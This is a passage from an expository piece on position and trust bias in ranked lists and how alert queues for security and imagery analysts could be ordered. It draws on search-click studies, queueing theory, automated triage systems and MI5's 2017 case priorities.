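The first term is the examination probability, the chance that someone looks at an item at a given rank. It depends only on rank, and the second term depends only on the item. *User Browsing Models* (Srikant, Basu and colleagues, 2010) credits the idea to Richardson and colleagues, who proposed measuring the first term by showing the same result at different positions and comparing its click rates.

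Suppose analysts would confirm a certain alert 80% of the time after reading it. If they always read the first alert in the queue but read the fifth only half the time, they would confirm this alert 80% of the time at rank 1 and 40% of the time at rank 5, even though they judge it the same way at both ranks once they read it.

In the cascade model, people start at the top of the list, consider each item in turn and stop as soon as they accept one. The chance that they reach a given rank is the chance that they rejected everything above it.

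Suppose the same alert is at rank 5 again. If the analyst has a 20% chance of accepting each of the four alerts above it, the analyst has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, chance of reaching it and a 33% chance of confirming it. If the four alerts above are more convincing, with a 60% chance each, the analyst reaches rank 5 less than 3% of the time and confirms the alert only 2% of the time. The examination model gives 40% in both cases because it does not account for the other alerts.

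Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested four explanations of position bias by altering the rankings of a major search engine and recording how clicks changed. The cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks, which supports the idea that searchers stop when satisfied, at least near the top of a page. The data did not fit the idea that some people click on the first result indiscriminately, or that attention simply fades with rank.

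The strict form of the model allows only one click per search, but later versions let people carry on after a click. Srikant and colleagues used clicks on the advertisements beside search results to check the assumption that people read downwards. When someone clicked on two advertisements in succession, the second click was more than two places out of order only about 5% of the time.

Srikant and colleagues also found a fault that both models share. They took searches in which someone had clicked on an advertisement low in the list, and so had presumably seen those above it. In these searches, a click in the middle was about 2.7 times as likely if there was also a click near the top. If only attention varied, the click near the top should have made no difference. People who search for a camera by name may want to buy it or only to read about it, and to a buyer all the advertisements are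 relevant.

Real alerts can come in groups. If a convoy is moving or an intruder is inside a network, one confirmed alert makes the others more likely to be real. A manager who saw confirmations bunched in certain shifts might conclude that the analysts had been more attentive then, when they had more confirmations because there were more real alerts to find.

**Trust bias.** Both models assume that people judge an item the same way wherever it appears. Trust bias is the part of position bias in which people who do look at an item judge it more favourably because it is ranked high. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, gave it a formula:

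P(click) = P(examined at rank) × [a × r + b × (1 − r)]

Here r is the chance that the item is relevant, a is the chance that someone who examines a relevant item accepts it, and b is the chance that someone who examines an irrelevant item accepts it. Both a and b can change with rank.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people accept the relevant and irrelevant items they examine, using two weeks of Gmail and Google Drive data with millions of searches and five or six results per search. The rate for relevant items hardly changed with rank, so people who examined a relevant item seldom missed it, even low in the list. The rate for irrelevant items was much higher near the top, and most of the error came from people accepting these items because they were ranked high.

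Suppose an alert has a 30% chance of being real and analysts who examine a real alert recognise it 95% of the time, whatever its rank. At rank 1, they always examine the alert and would confirm it 30% of the time if it were false. At rank 5, they examine it half the time, and when they do, they would confirm a false alert 5% of the time.

| | Rank 1 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of examination | 100% | 50% |
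| Chance of confirmation | 49.5% | 16% |
| Chance that a confirmed alert is real | 58% | 89% |

Analysts confirm the alert about three times as often at rank 1 as at rank 5, but a confirmation at rank 1 is much weaker evidence that the alert is real. The examination model would also underestimate how often analysts examine the fifth alert. Dividing 16% by 49.5% gives 32%, but the true figure is 50%. Agarwal and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy in their data, where their estimates of how often people examined the lower results rose once they allowed for trust bias.

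This seems to conflict with Guan and Cutrell's experiment, in which 13 of 18 people looked at the best result in fourth place and did not click on it. The difference may arise because people searching their own email usually know what they are looking for and recognise it at once, much as Guan and Cutrell's participants could recognise a homepage. The studies also measured examination differently. Guan and Cutrell used an eye tracker to record where people's eyes rested, while Agarwal and colleagues inferred examination from clicks alone. A glance that left no impression would therefore count as a look in Guan and Cutrell's study but probably not as an examination in Agarwal and colleagues' study.

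If the material explains the difference, trust bias should matter more for alerts that are hard to judge, such as a blurred shape under trees, than for those an analyst can judge at a glance, such as a large ship in clear water.

### Learning from biased verdicts

Position bias can also affect later rankings. Keane and colleagues warned that a page that happens to start near the top attracts clicks, and that a search engine that learns from clicks will then keep it there. A detector retrained on analysts' verdicts could have the same problem, since the alerts with verdicts are mostly the ones it ranked high.

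The usual remedy is to give extra weight to clicks on items that people rarely examine. If analysts examine alerts at some rank a quarter of the time, each confirmation there counts as four. Agarwal and colleagues added a discount for trust bias. In a live Gmail test with about 100 million searches per version, their method had a click-through rate 0.33% higher than a system that corrected only for examination, a small but statistically significant gain.

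Their discount would need changing for use on alerts, because they assumed, to keep the calculation simple, that half of all items are relevant. Under that assumption, the rates from the example give a confirmation at rank 1 a 76% chance of being correct. In a queue where 5% of alerts are real, the same rates give it a 14% chance.

These corrections depend on how well the model fits. *Generalized Position-Based Model* calls the examination model one of the two most widely adopted for estimating a new ranking's performance from past clicks, and says it can introduce significant bias where its assumptions fail. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) describes a test by Zou and colleagues in which four standard corrections, applied to a set of search clicks, did no better overall than a model trained on the raw clicks. A team that retrains on its analysts' verdicts should therefore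 check that a correction improves the ranking before relying on it.

### Whether analysts behave like searchers

None of these experiments tested analysts or anyone whose job was to find every relevant item. Most of the laboratory participants were students who saw about ten results and had little at stake. Whether the findings apply to an alert queue depends on the part of position bias in question.

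The cascade model is the least likely to carry over to alert queues. A searcher wants one good answer and can stop after finding it. In the Gmail and Google Drive data, each search allowed only one click because the list disappeared after the first. An analyst who confirms a missile launcher still has to review the rest of the queue, though the find could end the review early if reporting it took up the rest of the shift.

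Whether analysts skip alerts depends largely on the software. If it presents one alert at a time and requires a verdict before showing the next, analysts examine everything down to the effective cutoff and nothing below it, as the earlier calculations assume. If it shows a list and lets them choose, they are much like someone looking at a page of search results, and whether an alert is visible without scrolling may matter as much as its score.

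Requiring analysts to finish the list would also prevent skipping, if they have time to finish it. They could still open an alert without giving it much thought, and a log of opened alerts, like the one at Sandia, would not show this.

Training might help too. The German students, many of whom were studying information management, were much better than the Dublin students at finding a good result at the bottom of a page. This is weak evidence, because the experiments differed in many other ways, including the questions, the country and the decade. Position still influenced the German students' clicks.

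Fatigue could make the effects worse for analysts. The German students spent well under a minute on an average page, so they had no time to grow tired between the first result and the tenth. In the example 12-hour shift, the 400th alert comes up in the last hour. Analysts grow more tired as they work down the queue, and the web experiments cannot show the combined effect of rank and fatigue.

Real alerts also become rarer further down the queue. In the example, three in ten alerts in the top band are real, but only three in a hundred are real around the cutoff. Analysts therefore meet the longest runs of false alarms when they are most tired. If these runs make them less attentive, as the Sandia researchers feared, analysts would be more likely to miss a real alert low in the queue even if they ignored rank.

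Trust bias seems the most likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on wanting a single answer. Analysts who use a good detector learn that its top alerts are often real, and they can reasonably use that knowledge. Suppose a picture shows a pattern that is five times as likely with a real launcher as with a false alarm. That evidence raises the chance that an alert is real from 30% to 68% in the top band, but only from 3% to 13% near the cutoff. An analyst who confirms the first alert and dismisses the second, on equally good pictures, has not necessarily made a mistake.

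Treating an alert's high rank as evidence is a mistake when the analyst counts the same evidence twice. The detector's score and the analyst's judgment both rest on the same picture. If a row of fuel tanks looks enough like a launcher to trigger a false alert, it may well fool the analyst too, so the analyst's agreement adds much less than an independent check would. Rank is more useful as evidence when the analyst can check it against something the detector didn't use, such as an older image or a radio intercept.

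Trusting the ranking also becomes a mistake when it gets worse and analysts don't notice. The students who saw altered pages kept the habits they had formed on good rankings, and none of them suspected a change. Moving a detector from desert to forest could put analysts in the same situation, as could an adversary whose decoys reach the top of the queue. The decoys would take up review time, and analysts would be more inclined to believe them because they have learned to trust high-ranked alerts.

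Analysts who must open each alert will probably skip less than searchers do, but still rely on rank when a picture is ambiguous. Measuring how much they rely on it would require giving comparable analysts the same alerts in different orders.

### Both losses in one queue

In the example queue, the team reaches about 49 of the 60 real alerts. The calculation assumes that the team recognises every real alert it opens.

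Suppose instead that analysts recognise 95% of the real alerts in the top score band, 90% in the second, 80% in the third and 70% in the part of the fourth that they reach. These rates are invented, and the decline could come from tiredness, haste or low expectations. The team would then confirm about 44 real alerts. It would miss 11 that nobody opened and another five that analysts opened but misjudged. Recall would fall from 82% to 73%.

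These two losses need different remedies. A fourth analyst would reach about four more real alerts and, at these rates, recognise about three of them, but would not recover the five real alerts that colleagues had already dismissed. Having a second analyst read doubtful alerts might recover some of those five, but would leave less time for unopened alerts.

Trust bias would also add false confirmations near the top of the list. The top band holds 24 real alerts and 56 false ones. If analysts confirm 23 of the real alerts and 30% of the false ones, or about 17, more than two in five confirmed alerts are wrong. At an error rate of 5%, they would confirm only about three false alerts. A manager who counted confirmations would see 40 in the first case and 26 in the second, and might conclude that the less careful analysts had done better.

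## Choosing what to sort by

The examples so far rank alerts by confidence, as if every real alert mattered equally and took the same time to check. When alerts differ in importance or review time, analysts can achieve more in the same shift by working in a different order.

### Three alerts and ten minutes

Suppose an analyst has ten minutes left and three alerts to choose from. Each alert has a known chance of being real, a known review time, and a value that measures how much finding it matters if it is real. An alert's expected value is its chance of being real multiplied by its value.

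| Alert | Chance of being real | Value if real | Minutes to review | Expected value | Expected value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.4 | 5 | 8 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Sorting by confidence puts A first. Reviewing it takes all ten minutes, for an expected value of 0.9.

Sorting by confidence times value puts B first, and reviewing it leaves two minutes. A comes next but needs ten. An analyst who starts on A runs out of time and ends with an expected value of 2.0, while one who skips to C ends with 2.3.

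Sorting by expected value per minute puts C first and B second. The analyst finishes both in nine minutes, for an expected value of 2.3, about two and a half times what sorting by confidence achieves.

If all alerts had the same value and review time, the three rules would give the same order. A team that looks for one kind of object and checks each candidate in a few seconds can therefore sort by confidence. Sorting by confidence times value suits a queue in which alerts vary in value but take the same time to review.

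Sorting by value per minute doesn't need very accurate estimates. B would still rank above A if its chance of being real were 15% instead of 40%. But the rule can fail when one alert takes up much of the remaining time. With eight minutes instead of ten, an analyst who opens C first can't finish B, and ends with an expected value of 0.3 when B alone would have given 2.0. The shortfall is never more than the expected value of the first alert that doesn't fit, so it matters little over a shift with hundreds of alerts.

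Choosing the values is harder. Multiplying by them makes sense only if finding one alert with value 5 is worth as much as finding five with value 1, and many severity scales don't work that way. Security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. *Risk-Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (Moran, 2026) gives 9.8 as a typical score for a remote attack that takes over a whole database, and 3.1 for a local attack that only makes a system unavailable. Most teams would probably rather stop one of the database attacks than four of the local ones, but the four local scores add up to 12.4. A team could get better values by asking its staff how many missed fishing boats would be as bad as one missed launcher.

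### Sorting by deadline

Some alerts become worthless at a certain time, for instance when a suspicious payment goes through or a convoy drives away. Suppose the analyst has 20 minutes and must finish A within 12 minutes, B within 20 and C within 30. Working in order of deadline, the analyst finishes A after 10 minutes, B after 18 and C after 19, all in time. Working in order of value per minute, the analyst would finish A after 19 minutes, 7 minutes too late.

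For one analyst with all the alerts already in the queue, deadline order meets every deadline if any order can. But with only ten minutes left, an analyst following it would again open only A. Deadline order therefore works well only when the team can finish the queue. An overloaded team would usually do better to set aside alerts it can't finish in time and sort the rest by value per minute.

### When a human look changes the decision

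The rules so far assume that nothing happens to an alert until someone opens it. If software can close alerts or pass them on by itself, an analyst's review helps only when it changes what happens to the alert.

Let p be the chance that an alert is real, V the loss from ignoring a real alert and F the cost of acting on a false one. Ignoring the alert unread has an expected loss of p × V, and acting on it unread has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. If the software always picks the better option and analysts always judge correctly, then:

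value of a look = the smaller of p × V and (1 − p) × F

With F set to 1, the value of reviewing an alert is 0.1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C. A has the highest confidence but now ranks last, because passing it on unread would be right nine times out of ten. Reviewing an alert that is almost certainly false also has little value, unless missing a real one would be very harmful.

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at the security company Sophos that predicts whether an analyst would put an alert into an investigation. The system closes alerts it finds unlikely enough to be investigated and ranks the rest for analysts. Near-certain threats stay in the queue, presumably because someone still has to decide how to respond.

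Over six months of live use, the system handled about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, sparing analysts about 1.9 million. Its false-negative rate was 1.36%. If that rate is the share of alerts worth investigating that the system closed, and if such alerts made up about 13% of the total, as they did in its development data, then the system wrongly closed about 5,700 alerts. Whether the reduction in workload justified those errors depends on how serious the wrongly closed alerts were.

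None of this applies where a person must validate every target before anyone acts, as in the Pentagon's Maven system. There, an unread alert leads to no action, however high its confidence score, so reviewing an alert is worth p × V and near-certain alerts belong near the top of the queue.

### Putting scores on a common scale

All of these rules except deadline order need a probability, and a raw score may not be one. This may do little harm within one detector's list, since the order can be right even if the numbers are wrong. It matters more when a team merges lists from different detectors.

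Suppose a team watches a coast with radar and optical satellites. In past reviews, 20% of radar alerts that scored about 0.9 were real, compared with 50% of optical alerts that scored about 0.7. A merged list sorted by raw score would put the radar alerts first, although they are less than half as likely to be real. Instead, the team can replace each score with the share of past alerts at that score, from that detector, that turned out to be real. This method requires enough reviewed alerts from each detector at every score level, which a new sensor doesn't have.

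Quicker fixes can make the scores look comparable when they aren't. Rescaling each detector's scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't make a radar alert at 0.9 any more likely to be real. Taking the top alert from each list in turn gives both detectors equal space in the queue, even if one covers an empty sea. Moran tested a detector that scores network traffic by how unusual it looks, not by how likely it is to be an attack. Sorting by that score failed badly even after rescaling.

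The same problem arises when a team adds confidence to severity. In Moran's data, severity typically ranged from 5 to 10 and confidence from 0.5 to 0.95, so with a simple sum, severity would determine the order of nearly every pair of alerts.

### The search for missile sites

Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, tested how much a ranked list could speed up a search of south-eastern China. They trained a neural network on fewer than 100 examples of Chinese sites and ran it on about 19.6 million image chips. They then merged neighbouring detections into a ranked list of about 2,100 candidate places, which covered 0.15% of the area.

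Four people with no experience of analysing imagery each went through the candidates, taking 42 minutes on average, or about 1.2 seconds per candidate. A traditional visual search of the same 88,640 square kilometres took 81 times as long, or about 57 hours, and was about equally accurate. Because the novices could finish the list, its order affected how soon they saw each site but not which sites they saw.

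In 2020, Cannaday and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, searched the area again with a newer network. The new search cut the list to 354 candidates, which still included all 16 known sites, two of them discovered by the 2017 study. The 16 sites had an average rank of 62.8, compared with 8.5 in a perfect ranking, where they would fill the first 16 places.

The team then trained more networks to find the parts of a missile site: launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of launch vehicles. The software scanned a square 640 metres wide around each candidate at finer resolution and added the scores of any parts it found to the candidate's own score. The site detector might flag an odd-looking farm, but a farm is unlikely to have launch vehicles parked around it.

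Before adding the scores, the researchers had to make them comparable. Each score was a sum over the detections within a circle, with every detection weighted by its neighbours, so the maximum grew with the square of the number of detections that could fit. Halving the distance between chips quadruples that number and makes the maximum 16 times as high, although nothing on the ground has changed. Cannaday and colleagues therefore divided each score by its approximate maximum:

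maximum score = π² × (R ÷ s)⁴ × (2 − 4/e)

Here R is the radius of the circle, s is the distance between neighbouring chips and e is about 2.718. For the site detector, R was 300 metres and s about 75 metres, so the maximum was roughly 1,340.

| Scores used to rank the candidates | Average rank of the 16 sites |
|---|---|
| Site detector only | 62.8 |
| Site and missiles | 43.0 |
| Site and launch vehicles | 28.0 |
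| Site and all four parts, raw scores | 22.9 |
| Site and all four parts, common scale | 15.9 |

Experts chose the weights for both rows with all four parts, and they counted launch pads four times and vehicle groups twice. The common scale made no difference for the site detector alone, because dividing every score in a list by the same number doesn't change the order.

The average rank of 15.9 comes from the best of 20 versions, all tested on the same 16 sites, so it probably overstates how well the method would do at other sites. But even the worst version averaged 26.3, far better than 62.8.

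Comparisons with the 2017 detector are less clear because Cannaday and colleagues report two average ranks for it, 181.9 when comparing networks and 139.9 when comparing ways of combining scores. They don't explain the difference. Their claim of a roughly ninefold improvement since 2017 matches the 139.9 figure. The improvement from 62.8 to 15.9 doesn't depend on either number.

Later projects have divided the work in a similar way to find other rare objects. In *Where are the Whales* (Robinson, Goetz and colleagues, 2025), software marked places in satellite images where the sea looked unlike the water around it, a method that required no labelled examples. It marked 220 points in 1,056 square kilometres of Cape Cod Bay. Three experts each labelled every point, taking 31 minutes in total, or less than three seconds per look. Based on an earlier estimate of labelling speed, marking up that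 much imagery by hand would take about 35 hours.

In three test scenes, the marked points included 90% to 96% of the known whales. The two calm-water scenes produced about 280 false alarms each. The third, which had whitecaps, a larger area and a looser threshold, produced 3,622. Even with a good method, the list a team has to review can therefore be short for some scenes and unmanageable for others.

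### How far down the last real item lies

Average rank is a poor guide to how long it takes to find every real item, because that time depends on the rank of the last one. If 16 real sites have an average rank of 15.9, the last could be anywhere from 24th to 135th. At four minutes per candidate, a team would need about an hour and a half to reach it if it were 24th and nine hours if it were 135th.

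Cannaday and colleagues also tested filters that discard unlikely candidates, and compared them by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The filter with the best F1 score, 71%, kept 26 candidates but discarded one of the 16 sites. The shortest list that kept all 16 sites had 55 candidates and an F1 score of 45%.

The shorter list has the higher F1 score because F1 gives a missed site and a false alarm equal weight. The shorter list's 26 candidates included 11 false alarms, and the longer list's 55 included 39. The longer list is better if missing a site is worse than checking 28 more false alarms. At the pace of the novices in 2017, checking the 29 extra candidates would take 35 seconds.

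Some software defaults to the threshold that gives the best F1 score. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (Chern, Groener and colleagues, 2020) describes one example, a Lockheed Martin system for searching satellite images. In a test on 1,312 fracking wells, recall at that threshold was 90%, so the system missed about 130 wells. Users can lower the threshold, but they have to know there is a reason to.

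A search for landmines shows that the top of a ranked list can be misleading. *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and Ientilucci, 2026) compared ways of finding seven mines, each about 12 centimetres long, in a drone image with 272 colour bands. Each method proposed six places at a time. A simulated operator, who always knew the right answer, checked them, and the software then rescored the image using the colours of the mines found so far.

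| Method | Reviews to find the first mine | Reviews to find five | Reviews to find all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive coherence estimator | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Constrained energy minimisation | 7 | 17 | 22 |
| Matched filter | 16 | 27 | 38 |
| Spectral angle, uncentred | 1 | 9 | 2,897 |
| Spectral angle, centred | 3 | 136 | 4,558 |

The uncentred spectral angle method found five mines in nine reviews, almost as quickly as the best method, but needed 2,888 more reviews to find the other two. The matched filter found all seven mines in 38 reviews, but it found none in the first 15, so a team might have abandoned it after two batches. A real operator would make mistakes, and seven mines in one image are too few to show which method is best in general. But for work such as mine clearance, where one missed object can kill someone, testers should report the rank of the last real item as well as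 the average.

### Learning the order from past verdicts

A team can also train a model to predict what its analysts would do with an alert, and sort by that prediction. At Sandia, Bierma and colleagues used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to estimate the chance that an analyst would promote an alert instead of closing it. They trained it on about 10,000 labelled alerts from three months of records and tested it on later periods.

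Accuracy fell noticeably five to six months after the training period. The researchers suspect that attackers had changed their methods, in which case the model would need retraining at least twice a year.

Only seven of the model's inputs were more useful than a column of random numbers. Four described the alert's topic, and the other three were the day of the week, the day of the month and the month. The date inputs call for caution because a different analyst could be on triage duty each week, so the model may partly have learned who was working instead of which alerts were dangerous.

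Bierma and colleagues also studied which alerts analysts should label to improve the model. Labeling the alerts the model was least sure about raised its accuracy faster than labeling alerts chosen at random. A team with a learned ranking may therefore want to review some uncertain alerts even when others have a higher expected value, partly because a model trained only on the alerts people usually review gets few examples from below the cutoff.

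A later Sandia study had much less success with random forests. Kavaler, Hudson and Bierma, in *Exploiting Time and Subject Locality for Fast, Efficient, and Understandable Alert Triage*, examined 610,757 alerts, of which analysts had promoted 31,349. Their random forests correctly flagged none of the promoted alerts. This matters slightly less for a ranked queue, because a team working down a list needs only the order of the alerts. The AUROC was about 0.65, meaning a promoted alert outranked a closed one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random order.

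A much simpler method worked better. Sandia's software groups alerts on the same subject from the same batch, and analysts had given mixed verdicts in only 0.03% of groups. Kavaler and colleagues therefore proposed that analysts check a sample from each group and apply the verdict to the rest. If the verdicts in the sample were mixed, analysts would check the whole group. This method reproduced the analysts' verdicts on 99.1% of promoted alerts.

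Kavaler and colleagues report a workload reduction of 99.32% in their introduction but 92.322% near the end of the paper. The lower figure is more plausible, since analysts would still check at least 1% of each group. Verdicts may be more mixed outside Sandia, because Sandia's own analysts wrote the rules that form the groups.

For a ranked queue, the finding suggests showing one alert from each group first and holding back the others. Once an analyst has dismissed one of 50 near-identical alerts, looking at the other 49 is unlikely to change any decision.

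### Tests of severity, confidence and expert priorities

Moran compared sorting rules on recorded network attacks, using a measure that equals 1 when the most serious attacks come first. In one test with a deliberately weakened detector, sorting by confidence scored 0.004 over the first 100 alerts, an equal mix of confidence and severity scored 0.82, and severity alone scored 1. Moran's own formula scored 0.996.

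This is good evidence that sorting by confidence can fail badly when a detector stops working properly, because the detector may be most confident about false alarms. It is weaker evidence for sorting by severity, since the measure rewards severity. A perfect score also means that almost no false alarms in the test had high severities, though many probably would in a real queue.

Moran's formula starts with severity and subtracts a penalty for unreliable detections:

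priority = severity + κ × uncertainty × log₁₀(reliability)

The logarithm is zero or negative, so it acts as a penalty, which a team can increase by raising κ. With Moran's default of κ = 1, the penalty is small for familiar attacks, whose uncertainty is a tenth of their severity. An alert with severity 8 and reliability 0.1 gets a priority of 7.2, while one with severity 6 and reliability 0.95 gets just under 6. Multiplying severity by reliability would give 0.8 and 5.7, which reverses the order. Moran's formula therefore suits a team willing to check many false alarms to avoid missing a serious attack.

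*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Defender security software ranks incidents, which are bundles of related alerts. The method adapts a formula that search engines use to rank documents. An incident earns points for features such as the type of detection, the attack technique or the involvement of a critical machine.

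Rare features get more points. A feature that appears in 1 in 1,000 past incidents gets about three times as many as one that appears in 1 in 10. Each repeat of a feature adds fewer points than the last, so in an incident of average size, ten occurrences add only 2.5 times as many points as one. Security researchers can also adjust a feature's weight, mostly to lower it for noisy features.

To test the ranking, experts reviewed entire queues from 1,000 organisations without seeing any method's order, and chose the incidents to investigate first. The table gives the average share of each method's top ten that matched the experts' choices.

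| Order | Match with the experts' choices |
|---|---|
| Random | 9.5% |
| Time | 13.7% |
| Number of alerts in the incident | 46.7% |
| Highest severity | 52.1% |
| Rarity and repetition only | 78.6% |
| Full Microsoft ranking | 92.8% |

Freitas and colleagues say severity performed poorly partly because products and customers assign it on inconsistent scales. Most of the gain from 78.6% to 92.8% came from the researchers' adjustments. Security researchers also chose the reference incidents, so part of the match may reflect shared opinions about what is urgent. The test did not measure how many attacks each order would have stopped.

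The ranking also ignores review time. An incident with many different features tends to score higher but probably takes longer to investigate, so sorting by value per minute might produce a different list.

In live use, analysts opened alert details 5.8% more often for the ranking's top ten incidents than for the ten that severity order would have put first. Where the two lists differed, they opened details 56% more often for the ranking's choices. But the analysts saw the incidents in the new order, and Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that position may explain some of the difference. Randomly assigning organisations to one order or the other would show how much.

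## Managing the queue as new alerts arrive

The calculations so far assume that all of a shift's alerts are in the queue when the shift begins. In practice, alerts arrive while analysts work, and each new one goes above those with lower scores. An alert ranked tenth at noon can be fiftieth by one o'clock, although neither its score nor the object on the ground has changed.

### Three classes and 36 reviews an hour

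In a priority queue, the most important waiting item always goes next, however long the others have waited. Teams often use a few broad priority classes instead of exact scores.

In the example, 1,200 alerts arrive in a 12-hour shift, or 100 an hour, and the three analysts open 432, or 36 an hour. Suppose the software puts the 240 highest-scoring alerts in a high class, the next 168 in a medium class and the other 792 in a low class. Based on the earlier figures, about 40 of the 60 real alerts are in the high class, 8 in the medium class and 12 in the low class.

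If alerts arrive evenly, each hour brings 20 high, 14 medium and 66 low alerts. The analysts open all 34 high and medium alerts, which leaves time for two low alerts, or about 3% of them.

Now suppose high alerts rise to 24 an hour, which increases total volume by only 4%. High and medium alerts together then come to 38 an hour, two more than the team can open. Each hour the analysts open 24 high alerts, 12 medium ones and no low ones, and two medium alerts join the backlog. Queueing theorists call this starvation, which means that low-priority items never get service because higher-priority ones keep arriving.

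Analysts can still reach a starved alert during a quiet period, but only if the period is long. In the example, an alert that scores 0.60 is not far below the effective cutoff of 0.66, yet 128 unread alerts outrank it at the end of one busy shift. If arrivals then halved and the mix of scores stayed the same, analysts would have time each hour to open the new alerts that outrank it and about 13 of the older ones, so they would reach it in about ten hours. After two busy shifts, 256 unread alerts would outrank it, and reaching it would take about twenty hours.

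### How long each class waits

Counting places per hour shows which classes a team can keep up with, but not how long their alerts wait. Alan Cobham published the standard result for priority classes in 1954:

average wait of class i = W₀ ÷ [(1 − σᵢ₋₁) × (1 − σᵢ)]

Here σᵢ is the share of the team's capacity that class i and all the classes above it would use, and σ₀ is zero. W₀ is the average time until an analyst becomes free. In the example, the low alerts keep every analyst busy, and one of them finishes a review every 100 seconds on average. If review times vary widely, with many short ones and a few long ones, W₀ is also about 100 seconds, or 1.67 minutes.

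High alerts use 20/36 of capacity, or 0.56, so they wait an average of 1.67 ÷ 0.44, or just under four minutes. High and medium alerts together use 34/36, or 0.94, so medium alerts wait an average of 1.67 ÷ (0.44 × 0.056), or about 68 minutes. The team eventually opens every medium alert, but the wait is long because alerts arrive irregularly and a team with room for only two more alerts an hour recovers slowly from each small rush. On average, about 16 medium alerts are waiting.

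| High alerts per hour | Average wait, high | Average wait, medium | Low alerts opened per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 20 | 4 minutes | 68 minutes | 2 |
| 21 | 4 minutes | 144 minutes | 1 |
| 24 | 5 minutes | Grows without limit | 0 |

One extra high alert an hour more than doubles the wait for medium alerts but hardly changes the wait for high ones, so a manager who watches only high alerts would see no problem in any of these rows.

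The formula also shows what happens when too many alerts get top priority. If the team put all 34 high and medium alerts in one class, each would wait about 30 minutes. The average wait over both classes would stay the same, but the alerts that used to be high would wait eight times as long.

The formula doesn't work for a class that the team can't keep up with. For low alerts, σ is 100/36, or 2.8, so the formula gives a negative wait, which is meaningless. Their queue actually keeps growing, and so does the queue of medium alerts once high arrivals rise to 22 an hour.

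Even below that limit, the formula can give misleading waits. It assumes that alerts arrive independently, so it understates waits when alerts come in bursts, as the true alerts at Dartmouth College did in the early afternoon. It gives a long-run average, and a team that starts with an empty queue may not get near that average within a 12-hour shift. This version also assumes that every class takes equally long to review, that analysts finish the alert they have opened before starting a more urgent one, and that no alert expires or changes class.

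### Priorities at MI5 before the 2017 attacks

MI5, the United Kingdom's domestic security service, has to share out investigators in much the same way. In *Attacks in London and Manchester*, Anderson (2017), a barrister and former independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, assessed internal reviews by MI5 and the police of their work before four attacks that killed 36 people between March and June 2017.

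MI5's queue consists of investigations, which can last for years, and its officers grade them by judgment instead of using a software score.

| Grade | What it covers |
|---|---|
| P1 | Credible, actionable intelligence of attack planning, whether significant (P1a) or on a smaller scale (P1b) |
| P2 | Extremist activity that is high-risk and linked to attack planning (P2H), or medium-risk and not directly linked to it (P2M) |
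| P3 | Cases that need more work to determine whether there is a threat |
| P4 | People who were once a serious threat, such as released terrorist prisoners, and might become one again |

A P3 case is one that MI5 doesn't yet understand, so a lower grade doesn't always mean less danger. If MI5 keeps putting more urgent work first, it may never find out how dangerous a P3 case was.

In the first half of 2017, MI5 saw more people potentially involved in attack planning, its most urgent work, than in the whole of 2016. The case of Khuram Butt, who led the London Bridge attack on 3 June, shows how this increase affected less urgent work.

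MI5 began investigating Butt in mid-2015, after receiving information that he wanted to carry out an attack in Britain, and graded the investigation P2H. It suspended the investigation from February to April 2016, when the attack on the Bataclan theatre in Paris had stretched its resources. That September it lowered the grade to P2M. In March 2017 it suspended work on the other people in the same operation because of the large number of P1 investigations. It suspended the investigation of Butt again the following week, on 21 March, and reopened the operation on 5 May.

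While an investigation is suspended, MI5 takes no active steps and doesn't regularly review new intelligence about it. Much the same happens to medium alerts when high arrivals rise from 20 to 24. This similarity doesn't show that starvation caused the attack. Some intelligence gathering on Butt continued during the second suspension, and the investigation had been live again for four weeks by 3 June. Material that reached MI5 in the last two weeks before the attack didn't reveal the plan. In its own review, MI5 judged both suspensions appropriate, given its limited resources, and found no missed opportunity to prevent the attack.

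Suspension can also make it harder to grade a case correctly. In April 2017, with the investigation still suspended, MI5 changed its assessment of Butt from someone likely to threaten national security to someone who might. In May, after the case reopened, a separate assessment of whether Butt might attack alone changed from "medium" to "unresolved", meaning MI5 needed more intelligence. Anderson doesn't say the suspension caused either change. But investigators gather less evidence on a case that gets less attention, and they may then underestimate the danger.

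MI5 and the police also ran a wider review of how to improve their operations, but its terms of reference excluded the suspension of priority investigations. Lessons about suspending and reopening cases came from the separate review of the London Bridge attack. Anderson thought the wider review's focus "a little narrow" in hindsight.

Salman Abedi, who bombed the Manchester Arena on 22 May, was instead a closed subject, one of more than 20,000 people MI5 had once investigated but no longer considered a threat. MI5 had closed his file in July 2014, reopened it in October 2015 and closed it again the same day. An automated process searched data about closed subjects for signs that they had become active again, and picked out a small number, including Abedi, for a closer look. When Abedi attacked, MI5 was due to discuss them at a meeting nine days later, on 31 May.

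The delay came from waiting for a scheduled meeting. Anderson doesn't say that the process ranked the names, so this is not evidence that Abedi was ranked too low. If a team met monthly, a name would wait about 15 days on average, however alarming it was. A team can avoid this wait by sending the strongest results to someone straight away and keeping the meeting for the rest.

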